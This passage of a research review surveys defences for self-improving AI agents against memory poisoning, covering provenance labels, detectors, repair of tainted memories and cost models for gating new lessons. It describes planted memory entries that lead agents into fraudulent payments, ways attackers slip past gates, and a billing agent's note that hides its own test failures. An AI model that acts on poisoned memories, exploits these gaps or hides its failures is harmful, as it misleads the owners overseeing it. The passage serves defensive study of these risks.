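*A-MemGuard* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compares the reasoning that several related memories lead to, and treats a memory that leads to different reasoning as suspect. Wei, Yang and colleagues report that it cut attack success by more than 95% with little loss of performance on ordinary tasks. It makes the comparison when the agent is about to use its memories, so it isn't strictly a check before storage. Its tests also used different attacks from MemPoison, so the 95% doesn't show that it would beat the other defences there.

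This method works only when the agent has several related memories and most of them are sound. When the agent learns its first lesson about a topic, there are no related memories to compare it with. Planted entries can also multiply as the agent acts on them, so they may outnumber the sound ones.

Zahn and Chana propose combining outside sources. If source $i$ supports a claim with confidence $c_i$, their formula for the overall confidence is

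$$C=1-\prod_i(1-c_i).$$

Three sources with a confidence of 0.9 each give a combined confidence of 0.999. In a simulation with three sources, correct facts had an average confidence of 0.998 and incorrect ones 0.35, so a threshold of 0.95 separated them well.

The formula assumes that the sources are independent. If all three copied the same web page, the confidence should stay at 0.9. Repetition can also make a weakly supported claim look nearly certain, because ten sources with a confidence of only 0.3 each give a combined confidence of 0.97. An attacker could exploit this by posting the same claim in many places, so the system needs to trace where each source got its information before counting it.

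Waiting for a second source to confirm a lesson also delays learning. If the billing agent is the only agent that has seen its test fail at midnight, it may never get that confirmation.

### An agent that stores nothing new

Gao and colleagues also tested a control that rejects every new entry, which amounts to turning off learning. They removed a fact that the agent needed from the background memories and supplied it later as a legitimate update. The control blocked every attack, but the agents answered only 2.2% of the requests correctly.

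The researchers designed these requests to depend on new information, so the 2.2% isn't an estimate of how much an ordinary agent would lose. An agent whose model can already do most of its work would lose less. The control still shows why an attack success rate means little without a measure of how well the agent uses legitimate updates.

It also provides a rough floor for the attack figures. The agents' answers matched the attacker's target 3.7% of the time when the attacker had planted nothing in memory, presumably because of ordinary mistakes or scoring errors. The combined defence's 4% on openly wrong entries may therefore be as close to zero as this test can measure, though the control used modified tasks.

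### The cost when nobody attacks

Most entries that an agent stores have nothing to do with an attacker, so even small side effects from checking each entry can add up. Bhowmik (2026), in *The Price of Safety*, tested how four simple defences affect normal use by running them on conversations that contained no attacks. Each run used the first 150 turns of five long conversations, followed by 255 questions about them. Bhowmik repeated every run three times and used the same model for the agent and for any defence that needed one.

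Three defences checked text before it was stored. One searched for eight patterns typical of injected instructions, one blocked any text that did not come from the user, and one used the language model to judge whether each turn looked suspicious. A fourth used the model to judge each memory after retrieval. A final set of runs combined all four.

None of the four checks caused a detectable loss of accuracy. The pattern search and the source rule never blocked anything, and the suspicion check blocked 9 of 2,250 turns (0.4%). Compared with having no defence, the agent used 1.5% more tokens with the suspicion check, 3.0% more with the check after retrieval, and 4.5% more with all four together.

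The suspicion check appeared to raise accuracy by 4.7 points, but Bhowmik doesn't count this as a benefit, because blocking one turn changes which memories the agent extracts from later ones, and this alone can change the score. Accuracy in one conversation rose by 9 points even with the source rule, which blocked nothing. The margins of error were between 2.4 and 4.6 points, so a real loss of one or two points could have gone unnoticed.

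An earlier version of the study reported a loss of 4.4 points for the check after retrieval, but the agents with and without the defence used different models to answer questions. Bhowmik measured the effect of changing the model alone and found that it accounted for 2.9 of the 4.4 points. The remaining 1.5 points were within the margin of error. When both agents used the same model, the estimate became a gain of 0.6 points.

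Some of the harm also did not show up in accuracy. The check after retrieval withheld at least one memory on 14.9% of questions. In a sample of 50 withheld memories, a reviewer found good grounds for withholding only two. Another 26 were relevant to the question, but the agent's answer went from right without the defence to wrong with it in only three of those cases. The agent usually had other memories to rely on, but an agent with a single note about a rare problem would not.

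These small effects on normal use may not carry over to a self-improving agent. The source rule could not have blocked anything, because the system treated every turn as coming from the user. The same rule would block nearly everything the billing agent learns, because that agent learns mostly from files and test results. Bhowmik also tested no attacks, so the study doesn't show that these versions of the defences stop poisoning.

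Other detectors have reduced performance in normal use far more. Bhowmik cites a result from AgentDojo, a test of agents that read untrusted text, in which one detector's false alarms lowered GPT-4o's success rate on ordinary tasks from 69.0% to 41.5%.

### The results side by side

The table brings together the main results. Empty cells mean that the study did not measure that quantity in a comparable way.

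| Check | Attack success, without and with the check | Normal task success, without and with the check | Overhead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction scanner (Gao and colleagues) | 63% → 28% | 94% → 93% | |
| Filter for unusual text (Gao and colleagues) | 63% → 59% | 94% → 61% | |
| Language model as judge (Gao and colleagues) | 63% → 18% | 94% → 94% | |
| Consistency check (Gao and colleagues) | 63% → 20% | 94% → 94% | |
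| Combined defence (Gao and colleagues) | 63% → 11% | 94% → 94% | |
| Rejecting everything (Gao and colleagues) | 4% with the check | 2% with the check, on tasks that need an update | |
| Source and novelty gate, Wikipedia (Zahn and Chana) | | 85% → 98%, with noisy sources | No model calls to judge entries |
| Provenance term (Wu and colleagues) | 75% → 0% | 60.4% → 60.5% | Under 2% more computation for the whole scoring system |
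| Familiarity gate (Khan and colleagues) | 6% → 7% | | 2.7% more time |
| A-MemGuard (Wei and colleagues) | Cut by over 95% | Little cost reported | |
| Pattern search (Bhowmik) | | No detectable loss | No extra tokens |
| Suspicion check (Bhowmik) | | No detectable loss | 1.5% more tokens |
| Four defences together (Bhowmik) | | No detectable loss | 4.5% more tokens |

Only rows from the same study are directly comparable. The 0% for the provenance term comes from a test with four planted entries per run that didn't hide their origin, whereas MemPoison includes split and dormant attacks. Khan and colleagues had a low starting rate because they gave their agents both sides of each conflict. They measured the time on a version of the system that retrieved fewer records, where the gate had almost no effect on answers.

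The studies in the table with the most detailed attack results report little about overhead, and the study that measures overhead most carefully has no attack results. Anyone choosing a check therefore can't tell from these figures how much security an extra 1.5% in tokens would provide.

### Good memories that the checks reject

The 94% for the consistency check and the combined defence is limited evidence of how they affect normal use. Both admit the background memories automatically, and the normal tasks involved no other memories, so the two checks before storage had nothing to reject. A better test would send the agent genuine corrections, such as the customer's new email address, and count how many the checks accepted.

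The other checks had to judge the background memories. Gao and colleagues set the adjustable thresholds so that each check would reject about 15% of good memories in a separate sample. Yet most of these checks lowered success by only about a point. Perhaps the checks rejected fewer good memories in the main test, or another entry often had what the agents needed.

Because attacks are rare, a check that rejects only a small share of good entries can still reject more good entries than planted ones. Suppose one new entry in 1,000 is planted and a check catches 80% of planted entries. If it also rejects 0.4% of good entries, the rate for Bhowmik's suspicion check, it rejects about five good entries for every planted one. If it rejects 15% of good entries, it rejects nearly 190 for every planted one.

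The harm from wrongly rejecting an entry depends on what happens to it afterward. Zahn and Chana's gate moves rejected entries to an archive with a record of their source, so the owner can promote them later if new evidence supports them. A wrong rejection then delays a lesson instead of losing it, provided that someone checks the archive. Their Wikipedia gate made only one such error, rejecting one of the 73 true facts when it ran without verification labels.

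## Can an agent learn first and correct mistakes later?

Checking a lesson before storing it means judging it before the agent has used it. An agent can instead use every new lesson immediately, while the software around it limits what a bad lesson can do or removes it later. Two systems built this way stopped most planted instructions in tests and still let the agent use its memory. But a bad lesson can do harm before anyone notices it, and removing it properly requires finding the later lessons that came from it.

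### Why use a lesson before testing it?

An agent that learns first and corrects mistakes later can use new lessons sooner. If the billing agent learns in the morning that a customer's system rejects invoices with American-style dates, it can use that lesson in the afternoon.

Ordinary work also produces evidence without extra testing. Confirming a small improvement with PACE can take hundreds of test tasks, and a busy agent may do that many real ones in a week. This evidence is weaker than a test because it shows only how well the agent does with the lesson, not how well it would have done without it. The owner could find out by withholding the lesson from a random half of the tasks, but then the agent would benefit from it only half the time.

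A check made when a memory is used can also draw on the request, the other retrieved memories, and sometimes the action the agent is about to take, none of which is available before storage.

The harm from correcting mistakes later depends on how often the agent uses a bad lesson before someone stops it, and on how much damage each use does. Even a hundred needless weather checks do little harm, but a single payment to a fraudster may be impossible to recover.

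### Restricting what an untrusted lesson can do

Ouyang and Hou (2026), in *Memlineage*, let the agent store text from any source and restrict only its sensitive actions, such as sending money or email. Their system works as follows:

1. When the agent writes an entry, the system signs it and records its parents, which are the entries that were in the model's prompt at the time.
2. The system gives each parent a weight between 0 and 1 for its influence on the new entry. The simplest version gives every parent a weight of 1, while another asks a second model to estimate the weights.
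3. The new entry inherits the label of its least trusted parent, ignoring parents with low weights.
4. Before a sensitive action, the system checks the labels of the memories that supplied the details. If a detail came from outside text, the system can refuse the action, ask the user, or substitute a value from a trusted source.

Labels run from 0 for a trusted entry to 3 for outside text. If $w(p,c)$ is the weight of parent $p$ for the new entry $c$, and $\tau$ is the threshold, the rule in step 3 is

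$$\text{label}(c)=\max_{p:\,w(p,c)>\tau}\text{label}(p).$$

Suppose a stranger emails the billing agent a new bank account for a supplier, and the agent summarises the email in a note. The note inherits the email's label even though the agent wrote it. The agent can still use the note when the owner asks who has been in touch, but it can't rely on the note to send money to that account.

Ouyang and Hou compared this with simpler rules:

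| Rule | Attacks blocked | Ordinary uses of memory kept | Legitimate sensitive actions completed when the prompt also contained outside text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check signatures only | 1 of 3 | 4 of 4 | – |
| Recall nothing from memory | 3 of 3 | 0 of 4 | – |
| Block sensitive actions if outside text is in the prompt | 3 of 3 | 4 of 4 | 0 of 13 |
| MemLineage | 3 of 3 | 4 of 4 | 9 of 13 |

These cases were scripted and used no language model, so they show that the rules work as designed but not how often they would work in practice. The two middle rules are also simplified stand-ins for other researchers' systems. In a small live test, GPT-5.3-Codex carried out the planted instruction in 5 of 20 runs without a defence and in none of 20 with MemLineage.

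Blocking an attack doesn't complete the user's task. In six AgentDojo banking tests with an agent that trusted whatever its tools returned, every attack succeeded without a defence and none succeeded with MemLineage. But when the system only refused the attacker's payment, the agent completed two of the six tasks, no more than without a defence. Substituting trusted values raised this to four, but those values came from the benchmark's own correct answers. A real system would need a reliable source for them, such as the bank's record of the invoice.

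The bookkeeping takes less than a millisecond per operation. If a small model estimates the weights, each new entry also requires a call to that model.

The protection depends on complete records. If the system fails to record a note's parents, it treats the note as trusted, and the attack succeeds. A stricter setting refuses sensitive actions based on notes without parents, but it also blocks one of the four ordinary uses.

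Estimated weights cause a similar problem. In one of Ouyang and Hou's examples, the weight starts at 0.9 and falls by 30% each time the agent rewrites the text. After four rewrites it is 0.9 × 0.7⁴, or about 0.22. This is below the example's threshold of 0.3, so the system drops the warning label and treats text that came from an attacker as trusted.

MemLineage also does little about accidents. The billing agent based its note about the due-date test on its own work, so the note has no outside ancestor. The note causes harm by making the agent ignore something, which isn't a sensitive action that the system could block. The agent could keep using such a note indefinitely. The ancestry records would help an owner find later notes based on it, but Ouyang and Hou use the records to control actions and don't test cleaning up the memory.

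### Estimating what each memory changes

DriftGuard tries to identify the particular memory that is leading an agent astray. Pan, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *DriftGuard*, first build training examples from completed tasks:

1. They return to a point just before the agent acted, when it had four retrieved memories.
2. A language model rewrites one memory, removing any suspected harmful instruction and keeping the useful content.
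3. The agent continues from that point twice, once with the original memory and once with the rewritten one.
4. The researchers record whether the rewrite changed the next action, prevented an attack, prevented a policy violation, or turned a failure into a success. They repeat the comparison three times and take the majority result.

A model with seven billion parameters then learns to predict these four results from the information available before the action. When the agent is working, this model scores every retrieved memory. If any of the four predicted probabilities reaches a threshold, GPT-5.6 Sol rewrites the memory before the agent uses it.

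The table shows how well the small model found the memories that had diverted an agent running on GPT-5.6 Luna. AUROC is the chance that the detector ranks a random harmful memory above a random harmless one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The last two columns show the share of harmful memories found when each detector flags 10% of the harmless ones.

| Test | Harmful share of retrieved memories | AUROC | Found by DriftGuard | Found by Claude Opus 5, given examples |
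|---|---|---|---|---|
| MINJA | 6% | 0.94 | 67% | 53% |
| AgentPoison | 11% | 0.94 | 73% | 56% |
| MPBench | 4% | 0.83 | 55% | 40% |

At this setting on MPBench, DriftGuard flags about four harmless memories for every harmful one. If the agent retrieves four harmless memories at a time, and false alarms are independent, it needlessly rewrites at least one of them about a third of the time. A needless rewrite may leave most of a memory intact, but it can still hurt performance. When Pan and colleagues set the threshold so low that nearly every memory was rewritten, the agents' task success collapsed.

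Information available at the moment of use helped the detector. Its AUROC fell by 0.05 to 0.08 without the history of the current task.

Pan and colleagues then ran three kinds of poisoning attack on three other benchmarks. These are averages over the nine combinations:

| Defence | Attack success | Tasks completed | Extra time per task | Extra tokens per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36% | 44% | – | – |
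| SMSR, which repeats retrieval and execution | 27% | 47% | 17.2 s | 1,842 |
| Language model that reviews memories | 13% | 53% | 8.5 s | 3,127 |
| A-MemGuard | 10% | 56% | 6.2 s | 2,603 |
| DriftGuard | 5% | 62% | 1.5 s | 986 |

DriftGuard had the lowest attack success and the highest task completion in all nine combinations. But every combination included an attack, so the table doesn't show how much the rewriting hurts an agent whose memories are all sound. The researchers used examples from each benchmark to set its threshold, and they warn that the rewrites may not be safe against unfamiliar attacks.

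Producing the training examples takes computation beyond that needed to run the system. With four memories and three repeats, each decision point needs about 15 continuations of the task. The owner also needs saved states from which the agent and its tools can resume, and examples of attacks to train on.

The rewrite comes before the action, so a memory that DriftGuard catches the first time does no harm, but one it misses can do its full damage, possibly on every later task that retrieves it.

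Lessons derived from a bad lesson may be especially hard to catch. Suppose the billing agent retrieves both the planted note about the due-date test and a later note that repeats it. Rewriting only one of them wouldn't change the agent's behavior, because the other still contains the instruction to ignore the test, so the training procedure would label both notes harmless. Pan and colleagues acknowledge that changing one memory at a time misses such interactions. DriftGuard also rewrites only the memories the agent has just retrieved, and has no step for finding other stored memories derived from them.

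### Keeping the examples that later prove useful

An agent can also score its memories by what happens when it uses them. Sarukkai, Xie and Fatahalian (2025), in *Self-Generated In-Context Examples Improve LLM Agents for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks*, had agents store the full record of every task they solved and retrieve similar records for later tasks. Each record gets the score

$$Q=\frac{\sum_i o_i f_i}{\sum_i f_i},$$

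where $f_i$ is the number of times the agent retrieved the record during task $i$, and $o_i$ is 1 if that task succeeded and 0 if it failed. If the agent retrieved a record five times during successful tasks and five times during a failed one, its score is 0.5.

Five agents worked through the same training tasks, each with its own collection of records. Afterwards, the researchers built a single collection from the highest-scoring record of each task across all five. They also tried periodically replacing the worst collection with a copy of the best.

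| Method | Household tasks | Database queries | Combining elements in a game |
|---|---|---|---|
| A few human examples | 73% | 75% | 55% |
| Store every success | 89% | 79% | 64% |
| Replace whole collections | 91% | 78% | 64% |
| Select single records | 90% | 81% | 72% |
| Both kinds of selection | 93% | 82% | 69% |

Most of the improvement came from simply storing successes. Selecting single records added eight points in the game but only one or two elsewhere, which is within or close to the margin of error. Both kinds of selection need five times as many model calls during training, but no extra calls afterwards.

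The evidence also took time to accumulate. After 100 household tasks, agents with both kinds of selection scored 81%, compared with 84% for agents that stored every success. After 3,500 tasks, the agents with selection were ahead. Sarukkai and colleagues attribute some early drops to judging whole collections on too few tasks.

The score measures association, whereas DriftGuard's replays measure the effect of changing a memory. A helpful record will have a low score if the agent retrieves it mainly for hard tasks. A bad record can also lower the scores of sound ones that the agent retrieves with it. Comparing records of the same task reduces the first problem, since the agent will probably retrieve them in similar situations.

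A bad record can stay in use for a long time before selection removes it. The system replaces collections after 10, 20, 40 tasks and so on, so a record that arrives just after task 1,280 may influence the next 1,280 tasks. The system selects individual records only when training ends. It must log every retrieval and outcome, but it doesn't track which records influenced later ones, so a record that copies a mistake must get a bad score of its own before selection removes it.

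Sarukkai and colleagues tested whether this method is useful, but not whether it resists poisoning. A planted record that helps on ordinary tasks would score well until the attacker's chosen situation arose. The scores are also reliable only if task successes are reported correctly, as they are in these simulations. The billing agent's bad note would score well because it hides the failures that would count against it.

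### Deleting one lesson or restoring an old copy

Once an owner knows that a lesson is bad, the simplest responses are to delete it or to restore a full backup of the memory from before it arrived. Suppose the billing agent stores a planted note in March and its owner discovers the note in May. By then the agent has written 60 more notes, of which six repeat the planted advice and the other 54 are sound.

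| Response | Bad notes left | Good notes lost | What the owner needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete the planted note | 6 | 0 | The identity of the note |
| Restore the copy from before it | 0 | 54 | A saved copy and the date the note arrived |
| Delete the note and its descendants | 0 | 0 | Complete ancestry records |

The first row describes a common problem. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026) points out that one memory can leave traces in logs, summaries, search indexes and later lessons. Another survey, *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026), therefore treats repair as covering all the traces the owner can find. Even this may not be enough while the agent is running. *Forgetting Without Restarting* (2026) reports that deleting a stored record had no effect on how often its content leaked (86% to 100%), because the current session's summaries and plans still contained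 it.

Restoring an old copy removes descendants without anyone having to trace them, but it also discards everything good the agent has learned since. In the experiment by Sarukkai and colleagues, replacing whole collections gained two points on household tasks and nothing on the other two tests, and the researchers found valuable records even in poor collections. They replaced a collection with a better current one, though, so the results are only a rough guide and don't show how much an agent would lose by going back to an old copy.

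An owner who has kept the original task records can recover some of the lost learning. After the owner restores the March copy, the agent could write new lessons from the later records, leaving out tasks whose prompts included the planted note or a note derived from it. This takes computation and requires a log of what the agent retrieved. Neither deletion nor restoration reverses what the agent has already done, such as sending a payment or delivering faulty code.

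In *MEMOREPAIR*, Zhao, Dai and colleagues (2026) try to remove everything derived from a bad item while saving what is still useful. Their system first takes the item and its descendants out of use. It then works out which descendants it can rebuild from sound sources, chooses the ones worth the effort, and returns each to use only after it passes a set of checks.

In tests, six existing memory systems left 70% to 94% of the affected items available to the agent. MemoRepair left none, as its design guarantees when the ancestry records are complete. Most descendants were still lost, because MemoRepair rebuilt only 5% to 45% of those it considered repairable. That was more than 90% of the number it could rebuild by attempting every repair, and it used only 57% to 76% of the resources.

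Small gaps in the records matter a great deal. When the experimenters removed 1% of the ancestry links, 17.7% of the affected items stayed in use, and removing 5% left 61.8%. A single missing link hides everything beyond it. If finding an item depends on $d$ links in a row and each is missing with probability $p$, the chance of overlooking the item is

$$1-(1-p)^d.$$

With 19 links, this gives 17% and 62%, close to the measured results. (This calculation is not from the paper.)

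Cleaning the store also doesn't remove a lesson from a model's weights. In a test with a model trained on the affected material, the agent needed both retraining and a cleaned store. Retraining alone left 83% of actions relying on outdated information, because old summaries and procedures were still in the store. Cleaning the store alone stopped the agent from using those items but barely changed what the model had learned.

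Zhao and colleagues tested deletions, corrections and changes to software interfaces, but not deliberate poisoning. In each case, the system was told which item had become invalid, whereas the owner of a poisoned agent has to find the invalid items before correcting them.

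## How strict should the check be?

A gate is more useful the longer a bad lesson would otherwise go unnoticed. In the worked example below, a fairly strict gate is worth using if a bad lesson would do harm for more than about 28 rounds of work. The same arithmetic suggests reserving strict checks for lessons that could cause serious damage. An experiment with remembered facts supports that approach, but there is little evidence yet on lessons and skills.

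### When does a gate pay for itself?

The following model is a new calculation with invented numbers, not a published result. An agent proposes a change that is bad with probability $q$. A good change gains $g$ per round for $H$ rounds. A bad one does $h$ harm per round for $L$ rounds, until someone removes it and everything that came from it. The gate takes $d$ rounds to decide, and accepts a good change with probability $s$ and a bad one with probability $a$. Running the gate subtracts $c$ from the net gain for each proposal.

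Without the gate, the average proposal is worth $(1-q)gH-qhL$. With it, only a share $s$ of the good changes take effect, each $d$ rounds late, and a share $a$ of the bad ones still get through. The gate therefore pays when

$$qhL(1-a)>(1-q)\,g\,[H-s(H-d)]+c.$$

The left side is the harm that the gate prevents. The right side is the benefit that it loses, plus the cost of testing.

Suppose 10% of proposals are bad, a good change gains 0.1 units per round for 100 rounds, and a bad one loses 1 unit per round. The gate takes five rounds, accepts 80% of good changes and 5% of bad ones, and uses 0.5 units per proposal. Delays and wrong rejections lose an average of 24 rounds of gain per good change (100 − 0.8 × 95), so the gate loses 0.9 × 0.1 × 24 + 0.5 = 2.66 units per proposal. It saves 0.1 × 0.95 × 1 = 0.095 units per proposal for each round the harm would last, so it is worth using if the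 harm would last more than about 28 rounds.

The 24 in that sum is the number of rounds of benefit lost per good change. False rejection accounts for 20 of those rounds, because the gate refuses one good change in five, and delay accounts for the other four. In this example, an owner who wants faster learning should therefore improve the gate's accuracy before its speed.

| Value changed | Rounds of harm after which the gate pays |
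|---|---|
| None | 28 |
| The gate decides at once | 24 |
| The gate takes 20 rounds | 39 |
| It accepts 95% of good changes | 15 |
| It accepts 50% of good changes | 55 |
| It accepts 20% of bad changes | 33 |
| Testing costs 5 units | 75 |
| 1% of proposals are bad | 303 |
| 50% of proposals are bad | 4 |
| A bad change costs 10 units per round | 3 |

How much a stricter check helps depends heavily on the quality of the proposals. Wang and colleagues similarly report that SAGE, their statistical gate for edits to skills, helped most on tasks where the ordinary gate let in the most harmful edits, and made little difference elsewhere.

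Owners will find it hard to estimate how many proposals are bad. In *SkillCycle*, a 2026 paper on agents that revise their own skills, verification accepted two of ten proposed edits. One rejected edit had fixed three failures but caused six new ones. If most proposals were like that one, a gate's benefits would outweigh its drawbacks almost immediately. But the acceptance rate alone doesn't show how many of the eight rejected edits were harmful, useless or good.

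The model also gives all good changes the same value. If a gate accepted only 8% of them, as PACE did in the larger tests described earlier, it would be worthwhile only after about 93 rounds. That figure is too high for PACE, because PACE mostly rejects small improvements and keeps the large ones.

### What the model leaves out

If an agent can resubmit a rejected change and the gate tests it on new tasks, 96% of good changes pass within two attempts, and so do about 10% of bad ones. Even with the extra delay and testing, the gate becomes worthwhile after about 17 rounds instead of 28. But unlimited attempts are dangerous, because a bad change has an even chance of passing within 14. *Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems* (2026) examines this conflict between risk and continued improvement over an endless run.

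Later lessons can inherit an error. If each bad lesson led to one more that did equal harm, the gate would pay after 14 rounds. (Good lessons can lead to further good ones as well, which would push the figure back up.)

The gate is less useful against an attacker who has studied it. Suppose planted lessons pass as often as good ones, 80% of the time. The gate would then stop so little of the harm that the harm would have to last 133 rounds for the gate to be worth using. Requiring a larger improvement in the score, the usual way to make a gate stricter, may only reject more good lessons without stopping more planted ones.

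The model also measures a disaster only by its average loss. A lesson that loses 1,000 units once in a thousand rounds counts the same as one that loses 1 unit every round. An owner who couldn't survive the large loss should not treat them as equal.

### Three ways to be strict

An owner could apply one strict gate to every new lesson or only where mistakes would do serious harm. A third option is probation, in which the agent uses a new lesson immediately but with limited permissions until the lesson passes or fails the gate.

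To compare them, suppose the billing agent proposes 100 changes, of which 80 concern routine matters such as the wording of reminders and 20 concern payments. A bad routine change does 0.5 units of harm per round, and a bad payment change does 10. Someone removes a bad change of either kind after 20 rounds. During probation, a person approves each payment, which keeps half the benefit and prevents 90% of the harm. All other values are the same as before.

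| Arrangement | 80 routine changes | 20 payment changes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No gate | +640 | −220 | +420 |
| Strict gate for everything | +503 | +107 | +610 |
| Strict gate for payments, none for the rest | +640 | +107 | +747 |
| Probation for payments, none for the rest | +640 | +101 | +741 |
| The same, if real use helps the gate accept 95% of good changes | +640 | +127 | +767 |

The sums leave out the person's time. They suggest that matching the strictness of the check to the possible damage brings most of the improvement, and that probation helps only if it also produces better evidence.

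Sorting changes by risk, however, depends on classifying them correctly. A bad payment change that the system treats as routine does 200 units of damage before anyone removes it, which is more than the 137 units gained by exempting routine changes from the gate. An attacker would naturally try to disguise a payment instruction as a note about wording, so the system has to classify a change by what it could lead the agent to do.

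### Checks that depend on the action

The agent can avoid some of this guesswork by waiting until it is about to act to decide how much to check. *When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a shipping address stored sixty days ago. Although the memory is the same in both cases, the agent can reasonably use it without checking to send routine documents but should confirm it before shipping something valuable.

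Their system, AMV-Guard, estimates the chance that each fact behind an action is wrong, and runs a check only if the result could change the agent's decision. Sometimes the best decision is to refuse without checking. For example, suppose an address has a 10% chance of being wrong, refusing to ship costs 1 unit, and a check costs 0.05 units and is right 90% of the time. From their formulas, one can work out the best choice:

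- If a mistake would cost less than about 2.6 units, the agent should ship without checking.
- Between 2.6 and 77 units, it should check first.
- Above 77 units, it should refuse, because even a reassuring check leaves a 1.2% chance that the address is wrong.

An owner would presumably want to take over in the last case, or pay for a better check.

One experiment with AMV-Guard varied only the size of the loss a mistake would cause, keeping the action and the evidence the same. AMV-Guard ran checks in 0% of low-loss cases, 15.8% of medium-loss cases and 62.8% of high-loss cases. It allowed no harmful actions in the high-loss cases, whereas a version that ignored the size of the loss allowed them 64.2% of the time.

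A larger test used ToolSandbox, a simulated environment where an agent operates phone-like tools. Neither AMV-Guard nor a fixed checking policy with the same information approved any harmful actions. But AMV-Guard spent 33.9% less on checks and let the agent act in 44% of cases, compared with 39% under the fixed policy. The test was much harsher than ordinary work, since two thirds of the proposed actions would have been harmful.

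The results were weaker on AppWorld, another simulated set of apps, where the researchers used only part of the system. These are the main figures:

| AppWorld policy | Harmful actions approved | Tasks completed | Average cost of checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| No checks | 19.0% | 35.5% | 0 |
| Check everything | 6.3% | 11.0% | 5.60 |
| Fixed policy | 8.4% | 30.5% | 2.66 |
| AMV-Guard | 7.9% | 28.0% | 2.09 |

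AMV-Guard prevented more than half of the harmful actions, but the agent completed fewer tasks than it did without checks. The fixed policy prevented about as many harmful actions, but the agent completed somewhat fewer tasks than with AMV-Guard. These results are highly uncertain because the test used only 100 tasks, each run with and without outdated memories.

These experiments cover remembered facts, such as addresses and device settings. They don't show how to estimate the harm from a skill whose effects are hard to foresee. *Verilog-Evolve* (2026), which describes an agent that writes chip designs, uses a simpler rule for stored skills. The rule requires extra evidence for a high-risk candidate skill, even if the average score has improved.

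### The acceptance rule of July 2026

Yang (2026), in *Self-Aware Recursively Self-Improving Agents for Personal Singularity*, proposes a broader acceptance rule for changes to an agent. Let $A$ be the incumbent and $A'$ the candidate. The candidate must satisfy

$$\begin{aligned}
\text{Perf}(A')-\text{Perf}(A)&\ge\tau_p,\\
\text{Safe}(A')&\ge\tau_s,\\
\text{Risk}(A')-\text{Risk}(A)&\le\tau_r.
\end{aligned}$$

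The check measures performance on held-out tasks. It also requires prior approval for any new permissions, complete provenance, and a way for the owner to restore the old version. The agent does not control the thresholds or the tests.

Yang calls the process "risk-gated", but the formula sets a single limit on how much risk a change may add, without requiring a larger gain from a riskier change. A separate rule in the same paper sorts changes by risk. Low-risk changes that add no authority may take effect automatically after fixed tests, whereas changes to permissions, network access or model weights need human approval. Under that rule, the billing agent could learn a better wording for reminders by itself, but would need its owner's permission to start issuing refunds.

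A good performance score can't make up for failing the safety requirement, and this fixes one weakness of gates based on averages. But the limit on added risk applies to each change separately, so small increases could accumulate, as small losses can under SEAL. Only the safety requirement would stop them, and only if its tests detected the danger. The formula also doesn't specify how to measure risk.

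Yang's paper proposes a design but does not implement or test it. One of its hypotheses is that outside verification leads to fewer false promotions than an agent's own judgement. The Atari experiments described earlier give that hypothesis some support, but nobody appears to have tested the whole rule.

### Using a lesson on probation

Probation lets the agent benefit from a lesson during the test, but exposes the owner to some harm in the same period. Let $v$ be the share of the normal benefit that the agent keeps on probation, and let $r$ be the share of the normal harm that the restrictions fail to prevent. In the model above, early use is worthwhile when

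$$(1-q)\,g\,v>q\,h\,r.$$

The length of the test does not affect how strict the restrictions must be. If the agent keeps half the benefit, restrictions on payment lessons must prevent more than 95% of the harm. For a lesson that does only 1 unit of harm per round when it is bad, restrictions that keep half the benefit need to prevent just over half the harm.

Real use can also expose problems that prepared tests miss. *Governed Capability Evolution* (2026), which studies upgrades to robots and similar systems, compared sandbox tests with shadow deployment, in which a new version receives live inputs before it takes over. Shadow deployment revealed an average of 17 additional violations of intended policy per run, and 8 cases of unstable retrying that the sandbox tests could not detect. This supports the assumption of better evidence in the last row of the comparison, but doesn't show that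 the improvement would be as large as assumed there.

*Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (Lonkar, 2026) combines a strict test with probation. A candidate must first pass a statistical test and fixed checks, such as limits on permissions. It then enters a trial with restrictions on its users, tools or number of actions, and becomes permanent only if it meets criteria the owner set beforehand. A riskier change gets a narrower trial or needs human approval. The candidate may not change itself during the trial, because the owner would then be observing a different agent from the one that passed the test.

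Lonkar tested only the statistical part, in a simulation with invented candidates. The usual scoring program may overrate a candidate, so the gate also compares that program with a more trusted scorer on separate tasks. When the scoring program overrated candidates by 25 points, a gate that relied on it accepted a harmful candidate in 2,997 of 3,000 runs, while Lonkar's gate never accepted one.

The protection required a lot of data. Each good candidate improved the score by 25 points, but the gate accepted only 53% to 76% of these candidates when each comparison used 5,000 tasks. It accepted all of them when each comparison used 20,000. The billing agent could not use this gate because it has only twenty old bugs to test against.

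Other designs accept skills with less evidence. *Learning by Doing* (2026) describes a system in which a skill based on a single kind of attempt can enter the library as provisional. The search ranks it below better-supported skills, verified failures lower its rank further, and the system can remove it if agents don't use it. This suits rare procedures, for which a second success may take months. But a low rank makes agents less likely to try the skill, so evidence accumulates more slowly.

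*The Digital Apprentice* (2026) proposes giving each skill its own level of autonomy. Raising the level requires evidence and a person's authorisation, but the level drops automatically when the skill's quality falls. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) similarly separates the decision to activate a lesson from the decision about what the changed agent may do. The billing agent could then use a new lesson to draft payments long before its owner allowed it to send them.

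### Evidence that others can replay

An owner who relies on test results also needs to know that they are genuine. Huang and Huang (2025), in *Audited Skill-Graph Self-Improvement for Agentic LLMs*, published in December, propose that a skill should take effect only after a separate verifier has produced evidence that others can replay. The process has four steps:

1. The system extracts a reusable procedure from a successful task and states what the procedure needs and what it should produce.
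2. The verifier runs it on held-out tasks and under altered conditions.
3. The verifier saves the tool calls, results and software versions, with digital fingerprints that reveal later tampering.
4. If the skill passes, it joins a graph that records which skills can work together.

Someone can rerun the same tests later, for instance after an upgrade to the language model. In the decision model, this might shorten the time that a bad skill goes unnoticed, and it would make it harder for an agent to pass by falsifying its results. The gate would need more compute and storage to replay and store everything.

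Replayable evidence shows that a test happened as reported, but the test may still have been the wrong one to run. Even a perfect record of the billing agent's due-date test would be consistent with both the harmful note and the careful one, unless one of the altered conditions included midnight.

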